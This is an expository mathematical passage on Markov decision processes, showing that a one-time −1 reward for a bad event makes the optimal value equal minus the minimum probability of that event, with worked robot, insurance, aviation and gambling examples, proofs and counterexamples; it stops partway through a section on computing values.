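# Value functions with negative terminal rewards as probabilities of reaching a bad event in Markov decision processes

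## Markov decision processes and a reward that marks a bad event

If a decision-maker receives a reward of −1 the first time a bad event happens and 0 at all other times, the expected total reward is minus the probability of the event. The highest possible expected total is therefore minus the lowest probability that any plan can achieve. If the best plan still leaves a 3 per cent chance of the event, the best expected total is −0.03. This result belongs to the theory of Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of repeated choice under uncertainty. They grew out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Both fields have many methods for maximising expected total reward, and with this reward those methods find the plan that makes the event least likely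 and the event's probability under that plan.

Insurers have this problem with ruin, which happens when a company's surplus drops below zero. The company can influence the odds through its investments and through reinsurance, which means paying another insurer to take over part of each claim. *Ruin models with investment income* (2008) treats both choices together and includes a case that needs only arithmetic. Reinsurers charge more than the premium the company collects for the claims they take over, so full reinsurance loses money every year, but a company with enough capital earns the loss back in interest. If premiums are 10 million a year, full reinsurance costs 12 million, and safe investments pay 4 per cent, a company with more than 50 million in capital can pass on every claim and never face ruin. Below that, full reinsurance would slowly drain the capital, so the company has to choose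 how much risk to keep.

In aviation, the bad event is a collision, or a near miss close enough to count as one. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, worked on the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Earlier studies of that system had defined a conflict as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For a simplified encounter, Kochenderfer and colleagues gave a conflict a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. They then computed the expected total cost of telling the pilot to climb, telling the pilot to descend, and giving no instruction, and interpreted each cost as the probability of a conflict.

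Work of this kind led to ACAS X, now an international standard, which selects its advice from a table of expected penalties (Katz, Moss et al., 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Its designers also penalize alerts, though less than collisions, because needless alerts distract pilots. The numbers in the table are therefore no longer pure probabilities. Mid-air collisions have become very rare, at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet transports.

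### The parts of the model

All the definitions will use the same small example. A robot at a junction has to get home. It can cross the road, which breaks it with probability 0.10 and otherwise gets it home. Or it can take a detour, which breaks it with probability 0.04 and otherwise leads to a yard. From the yard it can only drive on, which breaks it with probability 0.04 and otherwise gets it home. Once home, it stays there. The bad event is that the robot breaks.

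A Markov decision process consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, transition probabilities and a reward. Both sets are finite here. The robot's states are the junction, the yard, home and broken, and its actions are "cross", "detour" and "drive". The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. For example, $P(\text{broken} \mid \text{junction}, \text{cross}) = 0.10$. The reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is a number $R(s,a)$.

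"Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A state must therefore include everything that affects the probabilities of the next step. For the robot, its location is enough. In the insurance model of *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (2013), the state must include the current interest rate as well as the surplus, because next year's interest rate depends on this year's. The probability of ruin in that model is therefore a function of both.

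A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. It may choose at random, and it may depend on the whole history. Other fields call it a strategy, scheduler or adversary. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example of a policy that does both. A system can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which completes it with probability 0.3 and otherwise sends the system back to the start, or by a risky procedure, which completes it with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in complete failure. Under their policy, the system takes the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on its first attempt, and the safe one on every later attempt. Its chance of ever failing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Always taking the safe procedure is simpler and better, because the system then never fails and eventually completes the task with probability 1.

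Once a policy is fixed, how the process runs depends only on chance. A sample path is one complete run, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, s_2, \dots$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The probability that a path begins with a given sequence of states and actions is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the transitions in that sequence.

The return $G$ of a sample path is the sum of all its rewards:

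$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t), \qquad \gamma = 1.$$

The number $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Many applications set it slightly below 1, which makes a reward smaller with each step of delay. Here it equals 1, so the sum is undiscounted and a breakdown at step 500 lowers it by as much as a breakdown at step 1.

The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected return of a process that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The optimal value is the best that any policy can do:

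$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}[G], \qquad V^{*}(s) = \sup_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s).$$

The supremum, or least upper bound, ranges over all policies, including those that choose at random or depend on history.

### Paying −1 exactly once

None of this says anything yet about bad events. The event reward brings them in, and its construction takes four steps.

1. Mark the bad states. Let $B$ be the set of all states in which the event is happening. For the robot, $B$ contains only "broken". For the simplified aircraft encounter, it contains every state in which the time to closest approach is zero and the difference in height is under 100 feet.
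2. Add one new state, the end state $\bot$. Every action taken there leads back to $\bot$.
3. Change the transitions out of the bad states, so that every action taken in $B$ leads to $\bot$ with probability 1, whatever would have followed in the original process.
4. Set the reward to −1 for any action taken in a bad state and to 0 for any action taken elsewhere, including in $\bot$.

In symbols:

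$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s \in B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad P(\bot \mid s,a) = 1 \ \text{ if } s \in B \cup \{\bot\}.$$

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, define the probability of reaching a set of states using the same construction with a reward of +1.

The end state prevents double counting. In the task example of Forejt and colleagues, the system can reset after a complete failure and try again. Suppose a policy always takes the risky procedure, resets after every failure and stops after a success. It fails at least once with probability 0.5, but its expected number of failures is 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 1. A reward of −1 for every failure would therefore give this policy a value of −1, as if failure were certain. With the end state, only the first failure counts, so the value is −0.5.

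The hitting time $T$ is the step at which the event first happens:

$$T = \min\{\, t \ge 0 : s_t \in B \,\},$$

with $T = \infty$ if the path never enters $B$. A path with a finite hitting time collects its −1 at step $T$, on the way from the bad state to $\bot$, and has a return of −1. A path with an infinite hitting time has a return of 0. No other return is possible. The minimum event probability from a state $s$ is the smallest probability of a finite hitting time that any policy can achieve,

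$$p_{\min}(s) = \inf_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty),$$

and the result at the head of the section becomes $V^{*}(s) = -p_{\min}(s)$.

Some papers give the reward one step earlier, on entering the bad state. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (Arming, Bartocci and colleagues, 2018) gives a reward of +1 for entering a target state that the process then never leaves. This earlier timing doesn't change the undiscounted return of a process that starts outside the target. But a process that starts in the target never enters it, so its return is 0 even though the event has happened. The paper's theorem includes a condition that excludes such starts. Giving the reward on the step out of the bad state makes that condition unnecessary, because a robot that is broken at the outset then has $T = 0$ and the correct return of −1.

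### The robot's two routes

From the junction, the robot has two policies that leave nothing to chance. The table lists every sample path that each of them allows.

| Route | Sample path | Probability | Hitting time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | junction, broken | 0.10 | 1 | −1 |
| Cross | junction, home | 0.90 | ∞ | 0 |
| Detour | junction, broken | 0.04 | 1 | −1 |
| Detour | junction, yard, broken | 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0384 | 2 | −1 |
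| Detour | junction, yard, home | 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216 | ∞ | 0 |

Crossing breaks the robot with probability 0.10. The detour breaks it with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.04 = 0.0784. The second risk is multiplied by 0.96 because the robot faces the danger of the drive only if it reaches the yard. In a thousand trips, the detour breaks about 22 fewer robots than crossing.

Choosing between the routes at random does not help. If the robot crosses with probability $q$ and otherwise takes the detour, it breaks with probability $0.0784 + 0.0216\,q$, which is smallest at $q = 0$. The minimum event probability at the junction is therefore 0.0784, and the optimal value there is −0.0784.

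With this sign convention, every value lies between −1 and 0, and a higher value means a safer state. The yard's optimal value of −0.04 is better than the junction's −0.0784 because the robot has already passed one of the two dangers. Home has the value 0, as does any state from which some policy is certain to avoid the event, such as the insurer having more than 50 million in capital. "Broken" has the value −1. The end state also has the value 0, although the robot can reach it only by breaking. A value includes only future rewards, and the robot has already received the −1 by then, so values can be used to compare safety only among states that come before the end state.

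Engineers often use costs instead of rewards. Kochenderfer and colleagues assign a cost of +1 to a conflict and look for the policy with the lowest expected cost, which lies between 0 and 1. Reversing the sign of every cost turns it into a reward, and minimizing expected cost becomes maximizing expected reward.

The zeros in the event reward matter as much as the −1, as Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) show in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*. The paper, whose motivating cases include ruin and air traffic, studies processes that stop on reaching either a target or an unsafe region. With a reward of 1 at the target, −1 in the unsafe region and 0 in between, the best policy is the one most likely to reach the target first. Adding 1 to every reward makes it best to stay away from both regions for as long as possible, because each step in between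 now adds 1 to the total. In a problem of fixed length, the same addition would not change the best policy, since every path would gain the same amount.

A small penalty for each step can also reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the robot receives a reward of −0.03 for each step it takes before it is home or broken. Crossing takes one step, so its value is −0.10 − 0.03 = −0.13. The detour takes 1.96 steps on average, so its value is −0.0784 − 0.0588 = −0.1372. Crossing is now the better policy, although it is still more dangerous, and neither 0.13 nor 0.1372 is a probability of breaking.

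### Events that depend on history

Marking bad states works only if the current state shows whether the event has happened, and often it doesn't. Suppose the bad event is that a building's alarm has been off twice, but the state records only whether the alarm is on or off now. The reward should be 0 the first time a path reaches "off" and −1 the second time. The state is the same both times, so a reward that depends only on the state and the action cannot differ between them.

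The remedy is to add a counter $u$ to the state, which records the number of steps so far at which the alarm was off, up to a maximum of 2. The new state is the pair $(s,u)$. When the process moves from $s$ to $s'$, $u$ increases by one if the alarm is off in $s'$ and $u < 2$, and otherwise stays the same. The probabilities of moving from $s$ to $s'$ do not change. The bad states are all pairs with $u = 2$, and the four steps of the construction apply as before.

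The flag must also account for the first state, so $u$ starts at 1 if the alarm is off at the start. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) handles this by adding a dummy step before the start, so that the first real state also updates the memory. The designer must also choose what "twice" means. Under the rule above, an alarm that stays off for two steps in a row triggers the event. If the event should be two separate failures, the flag must go up only when the alarm was on in $s$ and is off in $s'$.

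Computer scientists call the general form of this device a reward machine. It consists of a finite set of memory states, a rule for updating them, and a reward that depends on the memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has an example from mining, in which a delivery to the marketplace earns a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. The marketplace looks the same in both cases, so the machine has to record what the miner found. The memory can also be built from a formula. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, describes the usual method for goals stated in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on whole sequences, such as "visit the office and never enter the store room". A program turns the formula into an automaton, which is a memory of this kind, and joins it to the original process.

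Both motivating cases need such memory. In the aircraft model of Kochenderfer and colleagues, the pilot takes five seconds to respond to an advisory. Positions and speeds alone therefore do not determine where the aircraft will go, so the state also includes a variable for the advisory in force and the delay so far. In the insurance problem of *Minimizing the Ruin Probability under the Sparre Andersen Model* (2020), the chance of a new claim depends on how long ago the last one came. The company's wealth is therefore a sufficient state only when combined with the time since the last claim.

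With a flag added to the state, a policy can be a table with one action for each pair $(s,u)$. In the original process, this is a policy with memory, since it may choose different actions in the same state depending on whether the alarm has failed once or not at all. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses this correspondence in both settings it covers, discounted reward and average reward per step.

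Adding a flag with three values can triple the number of states, and the factors multiply when there are several flags. This matters most when the decision-maker has to learn the process from experience. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) warns that an ordinary learning method loses a great deal of reward while it learns if it ignores the special structure of the enlarged process. A flag with finitely many values also can't track every event. For example, "The alarm has been off on more days than it has been on" needs a counter without an upper limit, and therefore infinitely many states. The definition of Batz and colleagues covers countably infinite state sets, so the event reward still makes sense there, but a computer can no longer find the value by going through the states one by one.

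## Why the optimal value is minus the minimum probability of the event

Under the event reward, the return of a sample path is −1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so a policy's expected return is minus the probability of the event under that policy. Maximizing the expected return therefore means minimizing this probability, which is why $V^{*}(s) = -p_{\min}(s)$. The rest of the proof deals with the return being an infinite sum, since a sample path never ends, and with the possibility that there might be no best policy, since there are infinitely many to choose from.

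### The proof

Let the state and action sets be finite, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise.

1. A policy $\pi$ and a start state $s$ fix a probability measure on sample paths. They give a probability to every opening sequence of states and actions, and a theorem of Ionescu-Tulcea, which Chatterjee and colleagues also use, extends these probabilities to exactly one probability measure on infinite paths. The event $T < \infty$ has a probability under this measure because it splits into the separate cases $T = 0$, $T = 1$, $T = 2$ and so on, and the states up to step $n$ determine whether $T = n$.

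2. On each path the return is −1 if the hitting time is finite and 0 otherwise: $G = -\mathbf{1}\{T < \infty\}$.

3. The policy's value is therefore minus its event probability. The rewards up to step $n$ add up to $G_n = -\mathbf{1}\{T \le n\}$, which has the expectation $-\Pr^{\pi}_{s}(T \le n)$. As $n$ grows, $-G_n$ stays non-negative and never decreases. For such a sequence, the monotone convergence theorem makes the expectation of the limit equal to the limit of the expectations:

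$$V^{\pi}(s) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{s}[G_n] = -\lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T \le n) = -\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty).$$

4. The supremum of a set of negated numbers is the negated infimum of the numbers, so

$$V^{*}(s) = \sup_{\pi}\bigl(-\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty)\bigr) = -\inf_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty) = -p_{\min}(s).$$

5. A deterministic policy that looks only at the current state attains the infimum, so $p_{\min}(s)$ is a true minimum. This step needs a longer argument, which comes below.

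Step 3 needs a theorem because limits and expectations cannot always be interchanged. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets everything on each toss of a fair coin. After any number of tosses, her expected fortune is still 1, since a small chance of a huge fortune balances a large chance of nothing. But she is certain to lose everything eventually, so the expectation of her final fortune is 0. The monotone convergence theorem applies in step 3 because the event reward is never positive, whereas the gambler has both gains and losses.

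### One policy at a time

Steps 1 to 3 hold for every policy, including suboptimal ones. Crossing the road is worse than taking the detour, but its value is still −0.10 because crossing breaks the robot with probability 0.10. The lowest value of any policy is therefore minus the highest probability of the event under any policy.

Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes*, prove the identity for each policy, with a cost of +1 instead of a reward of −1. Their processes may have continuous states and actions. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At step 0, the total cost and the probability of having visited the target are both 1 if the process starts in the target and 0 otherwise. Each further step raises both the expected total cost and the probability of a visit by the probability that the first visit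 happens at exactly that step. The two quantities are therefore equal at every finite horizon, and also in the limit.

Because the identity holds for each policy, it holds for any collection $C$ of policies:

$$\sup_{\pi \in C} V^{\pi}(s) = -\inf_{\pi \in C} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T < \infty).$$

Suppose the robot's owner insists that it cross the road on at least half of its trips. The best permitted policy crosses with probability exactly 0.5 and breaks the robot with probability 0.0784 + 0.0216 × 0.5 = 0.0892, so the best value among the permitted policies is −0.0892.

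The same reasoning covers partial observation, in which the decision-maker does not see the full state. Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, lists several types of policy besides those that see everything, including policies that decide from the sequence of observations and policies that count steps. All of them still fix a probability measure on paths. For example, suppose a robot has to pass two gates that look identical to its camera. It must turn left at the first gate and right at the second, and a wrong turn breaks it. How well it can do depends on what its policy may use:

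| Permitted policies | Best policy | Event probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, using only the current image | Either fixed turn | 1 | −1 |
| Random, using only the current image | Left or right with probability 1/2 each | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Using all images so far | Left, then right | 0 | 0 |

The identity holds in every row, but the gates also show that step 5 depends on the agent seeing the state. If the agent sees only the current image, choosing actions at random helps, and remembering the past helps more.

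### Why some policy attains the minimum

When the decision-maker does see the state, neither randomness nor memory can lower the minimum. The reason begins with an equation for the minimum event probability in any state outside $B$:

$$p_{\min}(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\min}(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation with its signs reversed. No policy can make the probability of the event lower than the right-hand side, because once the process has reached $s'$, the remaining probability of the event is at least $p_{\min}(s')$. A policy can come arbitrarily close to this bound by taking the best first action and then continuing almost optimally.

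Let $f$ be the policy that takes a minimising action in every state. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives a short proof that such a policy is optimal, a result he credits to Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*. Imagine a plan that follows $f$ for $n$ steps and then switches to a policy whose event probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Since every action of $f$ attains the minimum in the equation, the whole plan has an event probability of at most $p_{\min}(s) + \varepsilon$. The probability that the event happens during the first $n$ steps cannot be larger than that. But during those steps the plan is simply $f$, so

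$$\Pr\nolimits^{f}_{s}(T \le n) \le p_{\min}(s) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Letting $n \to \infty$ and $\varepsilon \to 0$ gives $\Pr^{f}_{s}(T < \infty) \le p_{\min}(s)$. The probability under any policy is at least $p_{\min}(s)$, so the two are equal. The policy $f$ does not depend on the start state, so it attains the minimum from every state.

The proof requires finitely many actions in each state, so that a minimising action exists, but the number of states can be countably infinite. Under these conditions some policy minimises the probability of a bad event, but there may be no policy that maximises the probability of a good one. Ross retells an example of Strauch's in which the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state $i$ the decision-maker can either stop and receive a reward of $1 - 1/i$, or move to state $i + 1$ and receive nothing. If the reward is read as a probability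 of success, then stopping in state 10 succeeds with probability 0.9 and stopping in state 100 with probability 0.99. Stopping later is always better, but never stopping gives a probability of 0, so no policy attains the supremum of 1.

Even with finitely many states, a proof for the largest probability of reaching a target needs more care. An action that only waits leaves that probability unchanged, so it can look as good as any other, but waiting forever never reaches the target. Katoen's proof first removes every action that lowers the best achievable probability, then selects from the remaining actions one that can bring the process closer to the target. This precaution is unnecessary for a bad event, because the decision-maker wants to postpone the event forever.

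*Convergent Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk, 1975) shows that an optimal policy of this type exists for a wider class of rewards when there are finitely many states and actions. The rewards can include both positive and negative values, provided that their absolute values have a finite expected sum under every policy.

More than one policy may attain the same minimum probability. If the drive from the yard broke the robot with probability 0.0625 instead of 0.04, the detour would break it with probability 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625 = 0.10, the same as crossing. Both routes would then be optimal, and so would any random choice between them.

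A policy without memory, which looks only at the current state, is enough only when the state records all the history that matters to the event. Katoen describes a process with two actions in which the goal is to visit both a state labelled $a$ and a state labelled $b$. Every deterministic policy without memory achieves this with probability 0, because it always repeats the same action at the start state. Alternating between the actions achieves it with probability 1. Adding flags to the state, as for the alarm, removes the need for memory.

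### Action values, finite horizons and safety

The identity has three variants that later calculations use.

An action value is the expected return when the decision-maker takes a particular action first and follows a policy afterwards. The optimal action value $Q^{*}(s,a)$ assumes that everything after the first action is optimal. For a state outside $B$,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = -\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{\min}(s'),$$

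which is minus the smallest event probability still achievable after taking $a$ in $s$. At the junction, $Q^{*}$ is −0.10 for crossing and −0.0784 for the detour. The difference of 0.0216 is the additional risk from choosing the wrong route. In a bad state every action has the value −1, since the event has already happened.

For a finite horizon $N$, the decision-maker cares only about events up to step $N$. The sum of the rewards at steps $0, 1, \dots, N$ is $-\mathbf{1}\{T \le N\}$, so

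$$V^{*}_{N}(s) = -\inf_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T \le N).$$

This sum has $N + 1$ terms because the reward of −1 comes on the step out of the bad state. A robot that breaks on its first move receives this reward at step 1, so a program that added up only the reward at step 0 would give every route a value of 0.

The probability of staying safe forever is 1 minus the probability of the event. The largest probability that any policy can achieve is therefore

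$$\sup_{\pi} \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(T = \infty) = 1 - p_{\min}(s) = 1 + V^{*}(s).$$

For the robot at the junction, this gives 1 − 0.0784 = 0.9216, the probability of the path through the yard to home. With a finite horizon, $1 + V^{*}_{N}(s)$ is the largest probability of staying safe up to step $N$.

| Robot starting at the junction | Cross | Detour | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of breaking by step 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
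| Probability of breaking by step 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Probability of breaking by step 2, or ever | 0.10 | 0.0784 | 0.0784 |
| Probability of never breaking | 0.90 | 0.9216 | 0.9216 |

### Counterexamples to each assumption

Without the end state, repeated penalties distort a policy's value, as they did for the system that resets after each failure, and can also put policies in the wrong order. Suppose a designer gives −1 for every step in a bad state. A policy that enters the bad state with probability 0.05 and then stays there for ten steps has the value −0.05 × 10 = −0.5. A policy that enters with probability 0.20 and leaves after one step has the value −0.20. Maximising value selects the second policy, although it is four times as likely to cause the event. The value here is minus the expected number of steps in the bad state, not minus the probability of entering it. Maximising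 it is sensible if the bad state is a room with harmful radiation, where each minute adds to the dose.

Separate penalties for separate events cause a similar problem. A courier robot might receive −1 if it breaks and another −1 if it loses its parcel. On a mountain road, an avalanche strikes with probability 0.10 and causes both. On a city road, the robot breaks with probability 0.08 and loses its parcel with probability 0.08, but never both. The city road has the higher value (−0.16, against −0.20 for the mountain road), even though the probability that something goes wrong is also higher there (0.16, against 0.10).

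The general rule for two events $E_1$ and $E_2$ is

$$\Pr(E_1) + \Pr(E_2) = \Pr(E_1 \text{ or } E_2) + \Pr(E_1 \text{ and } E_2),$$

so the sum counts a double loss twice. Minus the value is still an upper bound on the probability of at least one loss, though it can exceed 1 and then gives no information. To get the probability itself, the designer has to put both losses into one set $B$ with a single end state. The values then become −0.10 and −0.16, and the mountain road is correctly ranked first.

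With infinitely many actions, a minimum may not exist. Suppose action $n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, causes the event with probability $1/n$ and otherwise leads to permanent safety. The infimum of these probabilities is 0, but no action attains it. Step 5 fails, but steps 1 to 4 still hold, so the optimal value is 0 and a decision-maker can get as close to it as desired.

With infinitely many actions, the finite-horizon values can also fail to converge to the infinite-horizon value $V^{*}$. *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming* (Maitra and Sudderth, 1990) gives an example in which a player chooses any positive integer $n$. The process then counts down from $n$ to 0 and gives a reward of −1 on arrival. The event is certain under every choice, so the infinite-horizon value is −1. But for any finite horizon $N$, the player can choose a number greater than $N$ and delay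 the event until after the horizon, so every finite-horizon value is 0. With finitely many states and actions, the finite-horizon values do converge to $V^{*}$.

Maitra and Sudderth designed the countdown to test step 1. Before the player chooses $n$, the process draws a number $x$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and the choice may depend on $x$. Some subsets of an uncountable set such as this interval are so irregular that they have no length, and a policy that uses them may not have well-defined event probabilities. Maitra and Sudderth divide the interval into irregular sets $B_1, B_2, \dots$ and consider the policy that chooses $n$ when $x$ lies in $B_n$. The probability that the countdown has ended by a given step then has only a lower and an upper estimate. The lower estimate is 0 at every step, while the upper one tends to 1. Using the lower estimates would give this policy a value of 0,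 although every one of its paths ends with a −1. Mathematicians usually exclude such policies by requiring measurability, a regularity condition that every policy satisfies when there are finitely many states and actions.

The identity also needs rewards of 0 before the event, as the step penalty at the junction showed, and no discount.

### From gambling to verification

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed the idea of choosing actions to optimise the probability of an event in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), before it was used in computer science. Their gambler has a current fortune and a set of available gambles, each a probability distribution over the next fortune. The gambler chooses a distribution directly, whereas the decision-maker in a Markov decision process chooses an action that produces one. Tkachev and colleagues describe this difference as mainly conceptual.

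The game of red and black is a standard problem in this theory. A gambler may bet any whole number of units up to the current fortune, and wins that amount with probability $p$ or loses it with probability $1 - p$. The aim is to reach a fortune of $N$ before going broke. Ross assigns a terminal reward of 1 for reaching $N$ and 0 for everything else, and notes that the expected total reward is then the probability of ever reaching $N$. This is the same identity with a good event in place of a bad one.

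Dubins and Savage proved that if $p$ is at most 1/2, the gambler should play boldly, which means always betting everything or just enough to reach the goal. Ross shows that if $p$ is at least 1/2, the timid strategy of always betting one unit is best. Take a gambler with 2 units who wants 4 and wins each bet with probability 0.4. Bold play settles the matter with a single bet and succeeds with probability 0.4. Under timid play the probability of success is

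$$\frac{1 - (0.6/0.4)^2}{1 - (0.6/0.4)^4} = \frac{1.25}{4.0625} \approx 0.31.$$

When the event reward is given for going broke, bold play has a value of −0.60 and timid play about −0.69. When $p$ is 0.6, timid play does better instead, going broke with probability 0.31, compared with 0.40 for bold play.

In the 1960s, mathematicians divided problems of this kind by the sign of the rewards. As Hordijk recounts, David Blackwell studied the positive case, where every reward is zero or more, and Strauch studied the negative case, where every reward is zero or less. The event reward belongs to the negative case. An example of Blackwell's, which Strauch published and Maitra and Sudderth retell, already uses this reward, though not by that name.

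In Blackwell's example, the player starts at the number 1 and must keep naming smaller fractions from a permitted set. A player who fails to do so enters a state that cannot be left, and receives a single reward of −1 on entering it. If the permitted fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the player can go on forever, and the value is 0. If they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, only finitely many smaller fractions remain after the first move, so the player eventually fails and the value is −1. The player can still survive any chosen number of moves by starting with a fraction close enough to 1, so the value over any finite horizon is 0.

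Computer scientists came to the same quantities through verification, the task of proving that a system behaves correctly. Tkachev and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis for processes with finitely many states and actions. In verification, a policy often represents choices that the designer does not control, such as the order in which the parts of a system act, so the designer wants a guarantee for the worst case. Katoen explains that if the event's largest probability over all policies is at most $\varepsilon$, the system stays safe with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever those choices are.

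Control engineers, who usually work with continuous states, had several ways of writing the probability of an event before they settled on a sum of costs. Tkachev and colleagues collect the formulas. With $\mathbf{1}_B(s)$ equal to 1 for a bad state and 0 for any other, the main ones agree on every path:

$$\mathbf{1}\{T \le n\} = \max_{t \le n} \mathbf{1}_B(s_t) = 1 - \prod_{t=0}^{n} \bigl(1 - \mathbf{1}_B(s_t)\bigr) = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \Bigl[\prod_{j=0}^{t-1} \bigl(1 - \mathbf{1}_B(s_j)\bigr)\Bigr] \mathbf{1}_B(s_t).$$

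The maximum and the first product are not sums of rewards, so the standard theory of total reward does not apply to them directly. The last expression is a sum, but each term depends on all the earlier states, because its product equals 1 only if the path has avoided $B$ so far. Tkachev and colleagues record whether the path has avoided $B$ in an additional two-valued variable, which plays the same role as the end state $\bot$. Each term then depends only on the current state of the enlarged process, so the general results on total cost apply to event probabilities.

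### Reaching a target before a forbidden set

Many practical problems have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, and involve a target to reach as well as states to avoid. Chatterjee and colleagues prove a theorem for this setting. A target set $O$ lies inside a safe set $K$, and every state outside $K$ is forbidden. Let $\tau_O$ be the first step at which the process is in the target and $\tau_F$ the first step at which it is in the forbidden set. The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ that maximises $\Pr^{\pi}_{x}(\tau_O < \tau_F)$, the probability of reaching the target before the forbidden set from the start state $x$.

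The theorem has four conditions:

- Some measurable rule assigns a permitted action to every state.
- In every safe state outside the target, the permitted actions form a compact set, which for sets of numbers means closed and bounded. This set must also vary with the state in a regular way (it must be upper hemicontinuous and weakly measurable).
- The transition probabilities are strongly Feller. This means that for every bounded measurable function $g$ of the next state, the expected value of $g$ is bounded and changes continuously with the current state and action.
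- Under every Markov policy, meaning one that uses only the current state and the step number, the process reaches either the target or the forbidden set in finite time.

Under these conditions, the largest probability $V_O(x)$ satisfies a Bellman equation, and a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state attains it. Such a policy is optimal exactly when, in every safe state outside the target, the expected value of $V_O$ at the next state under the policy's action equals $V_O$ at the current state.

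The strong Feller condition is restrictive. A vehicle that always moves exactly as its driver steers does not satisfy it, because the probability of landing in the target jumps from 0 to 1 at the target's edge. Random disturbances can smooth out the jump. Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate this with a point on a line that moves from $x$ to $x + a + w$, where the controller chooses $a$ between −1 and 1 and $w$ is standard normal noise. The target is the interval from −1 to 1, and the safe set is the interval from −3 to 3. With one move left, the best action brings $x + a$ as close to 0 as the limits on $a$ allow. From $x = 2$, choosing $a = -1$ reaches the target with probability 0.48, compared with 0.16 for $a = 0$. With more moves left, even this simple system has no closed formula for the best first action.

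The fourth condition connects this theorem to the event reward. If the process always ends in one of the two sets, the probabilities of reaching the target first and the forbidden set first add up to 1. Maximising one of them is then the same as minimising the other. Suppose the decision-maker receives 1 in the target and $-c$ in the forbidden set, for any $c \ge 0$. A policy that reaches the target first with probability $P$ has the value

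$$P - c(1 - P) = (1 + c)P - c,$$

which increases with $P$, so the size of the penalty does not affect which policy is best. The robot satisfies the condition, since both of its routes end at home or in a breakdown within two steps. Its best probability of getting home is 0.9216, and subtracting 1 gives its optimal value of −0.0784 under the event reward.

If the robot could also wait at the junction forever, minimizing its probability of breaking would no longer maximize its probability of getting home. Waiting never breaks the robot, so the minimum probability of breaking would fall to 0, while the maximum probability of getting home would still be 0.9216.

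The fourth condition is also needed to guarantee that a best policy exists, as an example adapted from Hordijk shows. At each step, the decision-maker chooses a number $b$ between 0 and 1/2. The process moves to the target with probability $b$, moves to the forbidden set with probability $b^2$, and otherwise stays where it is. The first three conditions hold. For a constant positive $b$, the probability of reaching the target first is $b/(b + b^2) = 1/(1 + b)$, which is 0.91 for $b = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $b = 0.01$. This probability approaches 1 as $b$ shrinks, but it is 0 at $b = 0$ because the process never moves. So no policy maximizes the probability of reaching the target, although $b = 0$ minimizes the probability of entering the forbidden set by making it 0.

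## Computing the value and checking the answer

The robot's minimum event probability could be found by listing sample paths, but this method fails for larger processes because a single loop can produce infinitely many paths. Programs instead assign each state a number and search for numbers that satisfy the Bellman equation. With the event reward and no discount, that equation can have many solutions, and some standard methods stop at a wrong one.

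### An equation with too many solutions

The general Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \Bigl[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Bigr].$$

For the event reward it becomes

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = \bot \\ -1 & \text{if } s \in B \\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

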